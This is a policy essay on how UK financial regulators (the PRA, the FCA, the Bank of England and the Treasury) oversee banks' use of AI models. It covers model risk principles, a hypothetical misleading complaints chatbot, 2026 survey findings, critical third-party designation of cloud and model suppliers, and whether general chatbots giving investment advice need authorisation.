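Banks have long used models to price loans and estimate losses, and a bad model can cost a bank a lot of money. The PRA published principles for managing this risk in 2023, and they took effect in May 2024. Their definition of a model is broad enough to cover systems that take in and produce text, so it can include language models.

The PRA expects a bank to keep an inventory of its models and grade each one by how much depends on it and how complex it is. When judging complexity, the bank can consider how explainable the model is and whether its data or design could be biased. A senior manager must be responsible for the whole framework. The bank should set standards for building and using models, have models checked by people who did not build them, and know what to do when one performs badly, such as limiting its use or returning the work to staff.

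The principles also cover models bought from suppliers. A bank should confirm that the supplier's model meets the bank's own validation standards and that the supplier's data and assumptions suit the purpose. It should also keep comparing the model's output with actual outcomes.

These expectations suit a credit-scoring product from a specialist supplier better than a frontier model. The bank's validators usually cannot see a frontier model's training data or inspect its internal workings, so they have to test it by asking it questions. The developer may also replace the model every few months, and the bank would then have to repeat its tests. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), industry responses called for closer scrutiny of third-party models and data.

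The principles apply in full only to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have the PRA's permission to calculate their capital needs with their own models, which leaves out many smaller banks and all insurers. They are also expectations rather than rules, so if a bank ignores them, the PRA has to rely on something binding, such as its rule that every firm must have effective risk management systems.

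### Outsourcing and operational resilience

A bank remains fully responsible for any work it pays another company to do. The FCA and the PRA both apply this principle, which is central to the outsourcing rules. For important functions, the bank must choose a capable supplier, supervise it, and have a plan for ending the arrangement. The contract should give the bank, its auditors and the regulators access to the relevant data and premises.

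The regulators thus use contracts to obtain rights over companies they do not supervise. This depends on the bank's bargaining power, and may fail with the "take-it-or-leave-it" suppliers that worried the FCA in 2024. If the bank cannot get the terms it needs for an important function, the rules imply that it should not sign the contract.

Operational resilience rules require a firm to identify the services whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the market, such as payments or access to cash. For each service, it must set a limit on disruption, identify the people, technology and suppliers the service depends on, and test whether the firm could stay within the limit in a severe but plausible crisis. A bank that uses an AI model in its payment checks should have a plan for when the model is unavailable. The rules deal less with a model that stays online but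 gives wrong answers.

### A complaints chatbot that misleads customers

In a hypothetical case, a large British bank connects a frontier model from an American developer to its complaints system. The model reads complaints, replies to customers and closes simple cases. It wrongly tells customers that they are always too late to complain about anything more than six years old, when they may have three years from the date they knew, or should have known, that they had grounds for complaint. Over four months, several thousand people give up on complaints that the ombudsman could have considered.

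The bank is responsible for this. The FCA's complaints rules require the bank to investigate each complaint competently, diligently and impartially and to tell customers about the ombudsman. The Consumer Duty applies too, since the bank could have foreseen that a language model would get some legal rules wrong. The FCA had already made clear in 2024 that it can hold firms accountable when their use of AI breaks its rules, according to Mondaq's *The FCA's AI Update*.

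The responsible manager might be the operations chief or the head of complaints. A manager who had staff test the chatbot on old complaints and check a sample of its replies every week, and who shut it down when the error appeared, would have a good defence. Saying that the developer had described the model as reliable would be a poor defence.

The FCA can demand a good deal of evidence from the bank:

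- the complaint files and the chatbot's replies
- the tests the bank ran before launch, and what it did about any failures
- the contract with the developer and the bank's checks on it
- the model's entry in the bank's inventory and any validation report
- papers showing what senior managers and the board knew

The FCA can also order a review by an outside expert, known as a "skilled person", under section 166 of the 2000 Act. The FCA says this power gives it "an independent view" of activities that concern it, as quoted in the National Pawnbroker Association's *FCA News and publication alerts* (2026).

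The Act requires anyone who provides services to the bank in relation to the matter under review to give the skilled person reasonable assistance, and the regulator can ask a court to enforce this. The duty would arguably cover the model's developer, which might have to say which version the bank was using and whether the fault was already known. In some formal investigations, the FCA's investigators can also require outsiders to answer questions or produce documents. Enforcing these demands against a company in California would take longer than asking a bank in London.

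The sanctions, however, apply only to the bank and its staff. The FCA could make the bank withdraw the chatbot, reopen the closed complaints and compensate customers. It could also publicly censure or fine the bank. The FCA usually bases a firm's fine on a percentage of revenue from the part of the business involved in the breach, up to 20% for the most serious breaches, then adjusts it for factors such as cooperation. A firm that settles early gets a 30% discount. The FCA could also fine the manager or, for serious misconduct, ban them from the industry. The PRA would get involved if the failure pointed to weak risk management across the bank.

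Something similar happened with ordinary software in April 2018, when TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The main supplier, SABIS, an IT company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, had built and run the system. In December 2022 the FCA and the PRA fined TSB £48.65 million, partly for managing the risks of outsourcing badly, but they did not fine SABIS. The PRA later fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised its supplier properly.

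The frontier developer in the example would also face no penalty, because it is outside the perimeter and has broken no FCA rule. The bank could change supplier or claim damages under its contract, though software contracts commonly cap them.

There is a good case for holding the bank responsible. The bank chose to use the model for this job, it cannot blame its supplier, and customers know whom to complain to. The arrangement works as long as the bank can find the model's faults itself.

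### What the 2026 survey found

On 26 October 2026, the two regulators published their fourth survey of AI in finance, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results. The regulators received answers from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms. Of these, 105 completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions on AI agents.

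86% of the firms were using AI. The figure was 75% in the 2024 survey and 58% in the 2022 survey, but the regulators warned against comparing the three figures directly because the surveys differed in scope and who answered. Generative AI made up 56% of the systems firms reported, and nearly a third of all systems were in operations and IT.

Of the 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year, but most agents had little autonomy. A firm can appear in more than one row of this table.

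| What the agents do | Share of firms | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% | 84 |
| Take actions within rules fixed in advance | 46% | 48 |
| Act with some autonomy, but need approval for certain steps | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

The last figure amounts to about two firms, so one more would have raised it by half, but it fits with other evidence. *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a *Financial Times* report, adds that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. In the survey, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

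Conversations with customers are changing faster. According to DIGIT, 16% of firms already used agents to automate customer communications, and 34% either did so or planned to. A faulty complaints chatbot is therefore a realistic problem for supervisors to prepare for.

The most worrying results concern firms' growing dependence on outside suppliers, especially for systems where mistakes would matter most. Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024, and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, up from 35%. The three largest providers of cloud and computing services accounted for 79% of the relationships reported in that market.

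Only 24% of surveyed firms said they had an in-depth understanding of their third-party AI systems, and 81% relied mainly on assurances from the supplier, as 凤凰网 reports. These figures weaken the argument that responsibility should rest with the bank, since the PRA expects banks to check bought-in models for themselves.

Internal controls were uneven too. In the full survey, 94% of firms had company-wide policies, principles or standards on AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, testing for data leaks or regular reviews of their systems. Among respondents, 57% rated the current risk of criminals using AI to exploit cyber weaknesses on a large scale as high or severe, and 80% gave that rating for the next one to three years.

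These findings are self-reported. The regulators described the results as evidence about the participants, a small fraction of the tens of thousands of firms the FCA oversees. Each firm also decided which of its systems were highly material. Because the survey counts systems, a tool that summarises meetings counts as much towards the 39% as one that approves or rejects mortgage applications.

### The FCA's AI Lab and the AI Consortium

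The FCA set up its AI Lab in October 2024 to work with firms before problems arise. The Lab's AI Spotlight displays projects firms have built. The Supercharged Sandbox is for early experiments. In April 2026, the FCA told the Treasury Committee that any financial firm could use it to test ideas with real-world datasets, extra computing power, software and cloud capacity, according to Regulation Tomorrow.

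AI Live Testing is for firms that are nearly ready to use an AI system with real customers or markets. Each firm works with FCA staff on how to test the system, what could go wrong and how to monitor it afterwards. The FCA took applications for the first group of firms from July to September 2025 and started work with them that October. NatWest, Monzo and Santander were among the participants. The FCA originally planned to run the process for about 12 months, with two groups of about five to ten firms and the option of taking more, and to end with an evaluation report.

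Live testing lets the FCA observe AI systems in use rather than learn about them later from complaints. But the scheme is small, and firms volunteer for it. Those confident enough to show their AI to the regulator are probably more careful than average, so the FCA will learn more about good practice than bad. The scheme also reaches the developers of the underlying models only indirectly, because it tests how a firm uses a model, and the firm can change only its own part of the system.

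The AI Consortium is mainly a forum for discussion. It can advise the regulators on gaps in the rules but cannot close them itself. Sarah Breeden of the Bank and David Geale of the FCA co-chair the group, which meets quarterly. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) state that members do not speak for their employers and that nobody should take their work as a sign of future policy.

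### The Treasury Committee's case against "wait and see"

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who examine the work of the Treasury and the financial regulators, published a report accusing the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA of a "wait and see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes the report as a challenge to the FCA's policy of relying on existing frameworks.

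The MPs accepted that AI could bring considerable benefits, but they were concerned that firms had adopted it widely while the authorities were still studying its effects. Firms using AI might refuse people credit or insurance for reasons nobody could explain to them. The technology might also shut out vulnerable customers, help fraudsters, or leave the whole sector dependent on a few American technology companies.

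They made three main demands. The Bank and the FCA should run AI-focused stress tests to show how firms and markets would cope with a major AI-related shock. By the end of 2026, the FCA should publish comprehensive, practical guidance on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and on what it expects of senior managers when AI causes harm. The Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the same date.

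The committee made a strong case for acting early. Supervisors often learn about a problem from complaints, and investigating it and imposing penalties can then take years, as it did at TSB. If one faulty model serves many firms, the harm could spread before the first case is finished. Stress tests and clear guidance would let firms correct weaknesses earlier.

Many firms also wanted guidance, though for commercial reasons. In its submission to the FCA, *FCA review into the long term impact of AI in retail financial services*, the industry body TheCityUK asked for "targeted clarity" on how existing rules apply to particular uses of AI, especially where unregulated technology providers are involved. Some of its members wanted non-binding worked scenarios, while others wanted the FCA to clarify only points where there was evidence of a real problem.

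### How the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA replied

The committee published the three replies on 16 April 2026. The Treasury agreed with the MPs that the risks needed effective management. According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary, its main point was that existing rules already require firms to manage technology risks, including those of AI. The use of AI in finance is therefore already regulated, and a bank that mistreats a customer breaks the same rules whether it uses AI or a spreadsheet.

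The Bank rejected the phrase "wait and see". Its best evidence was that the PRA had deliberately included factors relevant to AI in its 2023 model risk principles, well before the committee reported. The Financial Policy Committee had also asked the Bank and the FCA for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

The closest thing in the Bank's reply to the stress tests demanded was its research with international counterparts on simulations of markets in which AI agents trade. The aim was to learn when the agents might all buy or sell together and so make a crisis worse. A simulation by researchers at the Wharton School, described by 凤凰网, gives reason to think this could happen. Trading programs that never communicated with each other ended up manipulating prices simply by responding to one another's moves.

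The Bank had a reasonable argument for doing this research first. An ordinary stress test estimates what banks would lose in a given scenario, such as a fall in house prices. Economists have decades of data on house prices but almost none on markets full of AI agents, so an early test could produce precise figures based on guesswork. However, the research will not show supervisors whether a particular bank could cope if its main AI supplier failed tomorrow. A simpler exercise could show this without a new theory of how agents trade.

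The FCA defended its approach by saying that, over the previous 12 months, it had talked extensively with firms about how they used AI, what their data could support, and how accurate different generative models were. It argued that its sandbox and testing services are based on the 2024 *AI Update*, which had already explained how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply to AI. It was also waiting for the Mills Review, its study of how AI will change retail finance.

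The FCA had committed to publishing examples of good and poor practice, and wanted to gather them before writing. Henrike Mueller, who leads AI Live Testing, said in June that the publication had to be "grounded in the latest examples of industry practices", according to FOW (2026). That is a fair reason for some delay. Guidance written in 2024 would have contained little about agents, which four-fifths of firms in the full survey now use. But firms had to comply with the rules throughout, and since at least 2024 they had been asking what those rules meant for AI.

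### What the regulators have delivered

The FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October 2026, more than two months before the committee's deadline. The web page sets out good practice and areas for improvement, using examples from the FCA's supervision of firms, its discussions with industry and the AI Lab. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in an article republished as LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), says the guidance covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience.

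These subjects match the committee's request quite closely. The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon's (2026) report for the insurance trade press, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*. The survey figures published a week later suggest that the warning was needed.

Examples of this kind do not change the rules, so a firm does not necessarily break them by departing from an example or comply with them by copying one. But the examples do make ignorance a weaker excuse. If the FCA has described a poor way of checking a chatbot, a manager who uses that method a year later will find it harder to argue that they took reasonable steps. Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny and advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations.

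Other lawyers expect penalties. They told Law360, in *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, that the FCA had detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 firms and was ready to respond with supervision and enforcement. If so, the FCA is no longer waiting for complaints. Firms would probably learn more from a first enforcement case than they have from the guidance, because the FCA would have to state exactly which steps it considered unreasonable.

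The FCA is also changing how it works. Rusu (2026), its chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave the speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, which accompanied the guidance. According to LawFuel, she confirmed in the speech that the FCA is becoming an "agentic regulator", meaning that it uses AI agents itself.

On 19 November, the FCA (2026) launched a collection of real examples of AI in financial services to help firms spot trends and opportunities. The collection serves the government's aim of faster adoption more than the committee's concern about harm. On 24 November, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for companies that want to develop or deploy AI agents in finance. The FCA addressed it to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

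These expectations do not change which activities require authorisation. A technology provider may need authorisation if its agent carries on a regulated activity, such as arranging investments, but not if it only sells the agent to a bank.

Designating suppliers is the only one of the committee's three demands that would put an AI or cloud provider itself under the financial regulators' supervision. In April the Treasury said it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions before the end of the year.

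## Bringing a technology supplier under direct financial oversight

The Treasury designated the first four critical third parties, all cloud companies, in July 2026. Designation puts a supplier under the direct oversight of the FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England, even if it never deals with a bank's customers and holds no authorisation. It is also the most direct way existing financial law could apply to a model developer.

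The power grew out of worries about cloud computing. The FPC had monitored the financial sector's reliance on outside suppliers since 2017, and on cloud companies since 2018. In 2021 it concluded that this reliance could increase the risks to financial stability unless regulators oversaw the suppliers more directly, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024). Supervising each bank separately does little to stop a failure at a shared cloud provider from taking several banks offline at once, even if each bank has negotiated a good contract.

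Parliament added the power to the 2000 Act in 2023, and the regulators' detailed rules took effect on 1 January 2025. The rules applied to nobody for the next 18 months because the Treasury had not designated anyone. *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that a major cloud outage affected numerous financial firms during that gap, in October 2025.

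### The test in section 312L

Section 312L of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* applies to anyone who provides services to a regulated firm, a payment or electronic money company, or a piece of market infrastructure such as a clearing house. The Treasury may designate such a supplier only if it believes that a failure in those services, or a disruption to them, could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system. In forming that opinion, it must have regard to two factors:

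- how material the services are to essential activities, meaning those essential to the UK economy or to financial stability and confidence
- how many financial firms use the supplier, and of what type

The Treasury does not have to show that a failure is likely, because the Act says "could". It can also consider several services together, even if none of them would meet the test alone. The test neither mentions nor excludes AI, and a supplier does not have to be a technology company or have its headquarters in Britain.

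How well a supplier runs its business is not a factor in designation. According to a Treasury letter quoted by the law firm HSF Kramer, designation does not imply "any judgement on the quality, security or reliability" of a supplier's services.

### From recommendation to regulations

HM Treasury expects a designation to take about six months and to go through these steps:

1. The regulators recommend a supplier. The Treasury can also act without a recommendation.
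2. If the Treasury sees merit in the recommendation, it writes to the supplier, explains the process and invites a response.
3. The supplier usually has three months to respond in writing. It can meet officials and offer extra data, but does not have to.
4. The Treasury consults the regulators, as the Act requires, and anyone else it considers appropriate, such as other government departments.
5. The Treasury makes its decision, generally within three months of the supplier's deadline. If it decides to designate, it tells the supplier which services it considers material.
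6. The Treasury makes regulations that name the supplier and set the date on which designation takes effect. Neither House of Parliament debates or approves them.

The regulations name a legal entity rather than a service, so the Treasury has to pick the right company within a large corporate group. The regulators review the list from time to time and can recommend removing a company.

The Act lets a supplier appeal to a tribunal against the regulators' later orders and penalties, but not against the designation itself. To challenge that, the supplier would have to seek judicial review, in which a court considers only whether the decision was lawful.

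### What a designated company must do

Morrison Foerster lists six Fundamental Rules, which resemble the FCA's principles for regulated firms. A designated company must act prudently, with integrity, and with skill, care and diligence. It must also manage risk effectively, control its affairs responsibly, and deal openly and cooperatively with each regulator.

More specific duties apply to the services that matter to the financial system:

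- **Governance.** The company must make clear who is responsible for keeping these services resilient.
- **Supply chain.** It must manage the risks from its own suppliers. For a model developer, these would include the cloud companies that run its models.
- **Cyber resilience and change management.** It must protect its systems against attack and control the risks of updating them.
- **Scenario tests.** It must test whether it could keep a service going, or restore it in time, in a severe but plausible crisis.
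- **Self-assessment.** It must regularly assess its own compliance and report the results to the regulators.
- **Incident reports.** It must tell the regulators and the affected firms about major incidents, first with an early warning and later with fuller accounts.

The duty to manage changes could matter more for a model developer than for a cloud company. Banks expect a cloud server to behave the same way after an update, but a new version of a language model may answer the same question differently.

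### The regulators' powers

A regulator can demand information from a designated company and from other companies in its group if it reasonably needs the information for its functions under this part of the Act. The FCA could therefore question Google's AI researchers if their answers were relevant to the services that Google's cloud business provides to banks. Regulators can also order a skilled person's report, appoint investigators and, with a warrant, enter premises.

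Under section 312N, a regulator can direct a designated company to do something or stop doing it. The regulator can do this only if it considers the direction "necessary or expedient" for advancing its objectives, and it must give written reasons. The company can object and go to the tribunal, but an urgent direction can take effect immediately. If the direction is meant to reduce a threat to the financial system, nobody can claim damages from the company for obeying it in good faith. This protects a supplier that has to break a contract with one customer to keep the wider system running.

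If a supplier breaks the rules, a regulator can criticise it publicly, attach conditions to its services, ban it from serving financial firms, or ban those firms from using it. The chapter gives regulators no power to fine the supplier, and it excludes the section of the Act that lets people sue for damages over certain rule breaches.

The ban is the most severe sanction and probably the hardest to use. A regulator may impose one only if it is satisfied that the ban will not threaten financial stability. But the Treasury designates a supplier because the financial system might not cope without it, so a sudden ban could cause the crisis that the regime exists to prevent. A condition, such as taking on no new bank customers until the company fixes a fault, seems a more realistic penalty.

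### The first nine designations

The Treasury made the first regulations on 8 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *HM Treasury adopted regulations designating 4 cloud service providers*. It announced them two days later in the press release *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026), and they took effect on 13 July. They cover four companies:

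- Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL
- Google Cloud EMEA Limited
- Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited
- Oracle Corporation UK Limited

The Treasury's letter to MPs described Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle as the largest cloud providers to the UK financial sector. According to The Next Web's *The UK just declared Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle ‘critical’* (2026), the Treasury found that two-thirds of British firms rely on these four.

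At least two of the companies the Treasury named, Google and Microsoft, belong to groups that also build frontier models. The large cloud companies also sell other developers' models, so a bank can use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud or Anthropic's through Amazon's. The regulators may therefore already have some oversight of how banks get access to frontier models. How much depends on which cloud services the Treasury considered material, which its press release did not specify.

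A second group of critical third parties followed on 17 November. It included BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock is on the list because other financial institutions use its investment management software, Aladdin. Bloomberg supplies market data, and Form3 provides payments technology.

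That brings the total to nine. None of them mainly develops AI models, so OpenAI and Anthropic remain outside the regime. The Act doesn't limit the number of companies, but the government expects the list to stay short. The European Union, which has a similar regime for technology suppliers, named 19 companies in its first round in November 2025.

The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that oversight of a designated supplier covers only the resilience of the services it provides to UK finance. Designation does not make the supplier a regulated firm or change a bank's own duties to manage its suppliers.

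### A model developer used by forty firms

Suppose an American developer sells access to its model directly to forty British banks and insurers. Most use it to summarise documents and write code, and some to answer customers' questions. Four of the largest banks also use it to decide which payments to hold back as possible fraud. The Treasury has to decide whether the developer meets the test.

The developer clearly provides services to regulated firms, because it sells to them directly. This would be less clear if the banks bought the model through a cloud company, since the developer could argue that the cloud company provides the service. If the developer had published the model for download and the banks ran it on their own computers, the developer might not be providing them with a service.

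The Treasury would then consider how material the services are. If the model went offline for a day, staff could write their own summaries and customers would wait longer for answers, but this would not threaten the financial system. Payments, however, are essential to the economy, so the Treasury would want to know what the four banks would do without the model. If they could switch to older fraud software within an hour, the outage would probably be manageable. If they had retired that software, they would have to choose between delaying millions of payments and letting them through unchecked.

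On the second factor, forty firms are a tiny share of those the FCA regulates. But under the Act, the type of firm also matters, and four of the largest banks handle a large share of the country's payments. The case for designation would be weaker if four hundred mortgage brokers used the same model to write emails.

The Treasury should also consider what happens if the model stays online but stops working properly. If an update made it treat ordinary salary payments as suspicious, all four banks could start blocking wages on the same morning. 凤凰网 raises a similar possibility, in which one supplier's faulty software update causes several institutions' trading systems to miscalculate risk at the same time. A fault like this could reasonably count as a "failure in" the service, even without an outage.

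On these facts, the Treasury could justify designation if the four banks had no quick alternative, but would otherwise struggle to do so. Neither the developer's size and fame nor its model's capabilities would be decisive.

### What designation would give the regulators

If the Treasury did designate the developer, the regulators could make some demands of it but not others.

| Demand on the developer | Could the regulators insist? |
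|---|---|
| Test whether the banks' service would survive the loss of a data centre | Yes, this is a central duty |
| Tell banks and regulators about a major outage or security breach | Yes |
| Manage the risks of replacing the version that banks use | Yes, where the change could disrupt their service |
| Hand over test results on the model's errors | Probably, if they needed the results to oversee the service to banks |
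| Train the next model differently | Very unlikely |
| Delay a release to the general public | Very unlikely |
| Stop the model from misleading people who use the developer's own app | No, unless the fault also affected the service to finance |
| Compensate a bank's customers | The regime has no compensation scheme |

The Act leaves some doubt about whether the regulators' powers cover the training and release of models. The regulators may make rules only about the services a designated company provides to financial firms, but their power to give directions has no such limit. That power depends on the regulator's objectives, and the Bank's objective is the stability of the whole financial system. A regulator could try to argue that it can order a delay to an unusually dangerous release, such as a model that helped criminals attack banks, because the release would threaten that stability.

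It would be unwise to treat section 312N as a power to license frontier models, because the argument for doing so would face serious obstacles. The regulators have publicly described their role as overseeing the resilience of services to finance, and Parliament wrote these powers with suppliers' failures in mind. The developer could also challenge the direction before the tribunal.

In October 2026 the government proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and require developers to test their models, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece that criticises the proposal. Financial designation does not give the Treasury either power.

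### Whether to designate a model developer now

The best reason to act early is that many firms may unknowingly depend on the same few developers. Each bank knows which model it uses, but not how many of its competitors would also fail if that model did. The Bank of England and the FCA's 2024 survey found some concentration of this kind. The three most common suppliers accounted for 44% of reported model providers, compared with 73% for cloud and 33% for data.

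In the 2026 survey, 40% of respondents rated dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to do so within one to three years, according to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. The FCA's Mills Review predicted that much of the sector's critical infrastructure would run on AI by 2030. Designation takes about six months, and the company then needs time to prepare its tests and reports, so the Treasury will be too late if it waits until banks cannot work without a model.

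A supplier can also fail for non-technical reasons. In June 2026 the American government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, treated the episode as a warning that Britain cannot rely on its allies for technology. Designation could have required the developer to plan for a sudden withdrawal and explain to banks how they would move to another model, though it would not have let the Bank overrule the American government.

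The main objection to designating a developer now is that none may yet meet the legal test. The service must matter to something essential, not just be widely used. Firms rated only about 7% of the AI systems they reported in 2026 as highly material, down from 16% in 2024, although the number of such systems rose. The 44% figure is also two years old and counts suppliers of all kinds of models, so it does not show how many large banks rely on one frontier developer for payments or trading.

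Banks may also find it easier to replace a model than a cloud provider. Moving a bank's records and software to another cloud can take years. Changing the model behind a chatbot may take days, although the bank would have to test the new one before using it with customers. If banks keep a second model ready, losing the first is much less dangerous. The FCA and the PRA can push banks to do that under their existing resilience rules.

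Regulation also has drawbacks. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. A developer with few British customers might respond to new duties by offering banks less. This is a weaker objection to designating one of the largest developers, which would have more British business to lose. Oversight that covers only the developer's services to financial firms should not require a separate release process for the public.

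Banks might also treat designation as a seal of approval, although the Treasury has clearly said it is not one. Most surveyed firms already rely on their suppliers' assurances about AI. A bank that then checked its model even less carefully could be worse off, because the regulators would test whether the service keeps running, but customers also need correct answers.

Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, welcomed the July designations but was cautious about going further. According to HSF Kramer, she thought ministers might eventually have to bring individual AI companies into the regime. Her caution seems to fit the public evidence, which supports preparing to designate a developer more strongly than designating a particular one today. The case for designating one now would quickly become stronger if the regulators found several large banks using the same model for an essential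 service with no workable substitute.

The regulators will soon have better information for identifying any such case. From 18 March 2027, new rules will require many firms to keep a register of their material third-party arrangements and submit it every year. The FCA has indicated that it will use the registers to identify suppliers for the Treasury to consider. How useful the registers are for AI will depend on whether they show a model's developer as well as the cloud company that sold it.

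In November 2026 the regulators opened a consultation on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical third parties, with a deadline of 19 January 2027. They asked for data on income from the relevant services, both from designated companies and from companies that think they are likely to be designated, as Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports. A model developer that expects designation could therefore send the regulators its data before the Treasury writes to it.

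## When a general-purpose chatbot gives financial guidance

Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to buy a particular fund is dealing directly with the model's developer, with no bank in between for the FCA to supervise. Designating the developer as a critical third party would not let the FCA supervise the conversation either, because that regime covers only services to financial firms. It could do so only if the developer itself needed authorisation. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the FCA considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit, but a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it.

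Many people already use chatbots for financial guidance. In July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering buying some. About 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing, and 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated.

### When advice needs authorisation

Section 19 of the 2000 Act bans unauthorised regulated activity by anyone, including American technology companies. A chatbot provider could argue that its activity is not on the Treasury's list, is not carried on by way of business, or does not take place in the United Kingdom.

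The relevant regulated activity is usually advising on investments. The Treasury's order defines this as advice to an investor or potential investor on the merits of buying, selling, holding or otherwise dealing in a particular investment. This covers shares, funds and personal pensions but not ordinary savings accounts, so a chatbot can recommend a named bank's savings account without giving regulated advice. The order lists mortgage advice and debt counselling as separate regulated activities.

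Advice is regulated only if it concerns a particular investment, for example by telling someone to buy a named fund. Anyone may say that shares have usually beaten cash over long periods, because that is generic advice.

*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) describes regulated advice as a personal recommendation based on individual circumstances. That is the right test for most authorised firms, but for an unauthorised company the definition also covers advice on the merits of a named investment, even if the adviser knows nothing about the customer. An unauthorised chatbot provider can therefore be giving regulated advice even if its chatbot never asked about the user's income.

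Nor does it matter that software wrote the answer. Robo-advisers, which recommend investments through automated questionnaires, already need authorisation.

The business test is more helpful to developers. A company meets it only if it carries on the business of engaging in investment activities, such as advising or arranging deals. A developer could argue that it sells a general tool, which people also use for recipes and code. The FCA could reply that a company selling answers for a monthly fee, many of them about money, gives advice continuously and for profit. No court seems to have ruled on the point.

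Another exclusion covers newspapers and regularly updated information services whose main purpose is not to give investment advice. A developer might try to rely on it, but a private answer written for one person has little in common with a newspaper's share tips.

### When an answer counts as a financial promotion

Section 21 of the Act, which covers advertising, bars anyone acting in the course of business from communicating an "invitation or inducement to engage in investment activity" unless they are authorised or an authorised firm has approved the content. Breaching either section 21 or section 19 is a crime.

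An inducement has to contain some element of persuasion. A chatbot that neutrally lists the charges on three funds is probably not promoting any of them. If a fund company pays to appear first, and the chatbot urges the user to open an account today, the answer is much more likely to count as a promotion.

One exemption from section 21 covers a one-off message to a single person if the sender chose the product with that person's circumstances in mind and the message is not part of an organised marketing campaign. Tailoring an answer to the user can therefore make it less likely to be restricted as an advertisement under section 21, but more likely to be regulated as advice under section 19.

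### Providers outside the United Kingdom

According to the FCA's perimeter guidance, a company can carry on a regulated activity in the United Kingdom over the internet without an office there. But the Treasury's order excludes some activities of overseas companies, including investment advice that results from a "legitimate approach". The term covers cases where a British customer contacts a foreign adviser unprompted or in response to marketing that complied with section 21.

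The exclusion applies only if the company does not carry on investment activities from a permanent place of business in the United Kingdom. An American developer with a London research office might still qualify if nobody there was involved in investment advice. The exclusion would be harder to use if the developer had advertised its chatbot to British users as a way to choose investments.

Section 21 covers messages from abroad if they are capable of having an effect in the United Kingdom. An answer urging a user in Leeds to buy a fund would meet that condition even if a computer abroad produced it.

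### Four conversations with a chatbot

These hypothetical exchanges illustrate the rules. In each, a British user is talking to a general-purpose chatbot run by an American developer.

| Exchange | What is clear | What is open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks what an ISA is. The chatbot explains that it is an account whose returns are free of UK tax. | This is information. Nobody needs authorisation to give it, even if they get the yearly allowance wrong. | Almost nothing |
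| The user has £10,000 to put away for ten years and asks whether to choose cash or shares. The chatbot favours shares. | This is generic advice, because it concerns no particular investment. | How far the chatbot can narrow the choice over several messages before it is steering the user to one product |
| The user gives her age, income and debts and asks which fund to buy. The chatbot names one and says it suits her. | A human adviser in London would need authorisation to do this for a living. | Whether the developer advises by way of business, and whether the overseas exclusion protects it |
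| The user asks whether to move a named personal pension to a named rival. The chatbot recommends the move and, acting as an agent, submits the forms. | The recommendation concerns particular investments. A business that handles such moves for customers would normally be arranging deals, another regulated activity. | The same points, and whether the developer arranges the move or only supplies a tool that the user operates |

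The FCA's position covers the third exchange as well as the first two, and some lawyers think it is wrong. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, a solicitor's article for financial advisers, Fatchett (2026) argues that the position "deserves serious scrutiny". His firm tested it by asking several widely available models for specific financial advice. He acknowledges "genuine legal complications".

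The FCA's distinction between general and purpose-built tools does not appear in section 19. The best legal basis for the distinction is the business test, since a company that builds an investment adviser is plainly in the business of advising. But two chatbots could give the same user identical recommendations, and only one company would need authorisation. The distinction will also become harder to apply if general chatbots add features for managing money.

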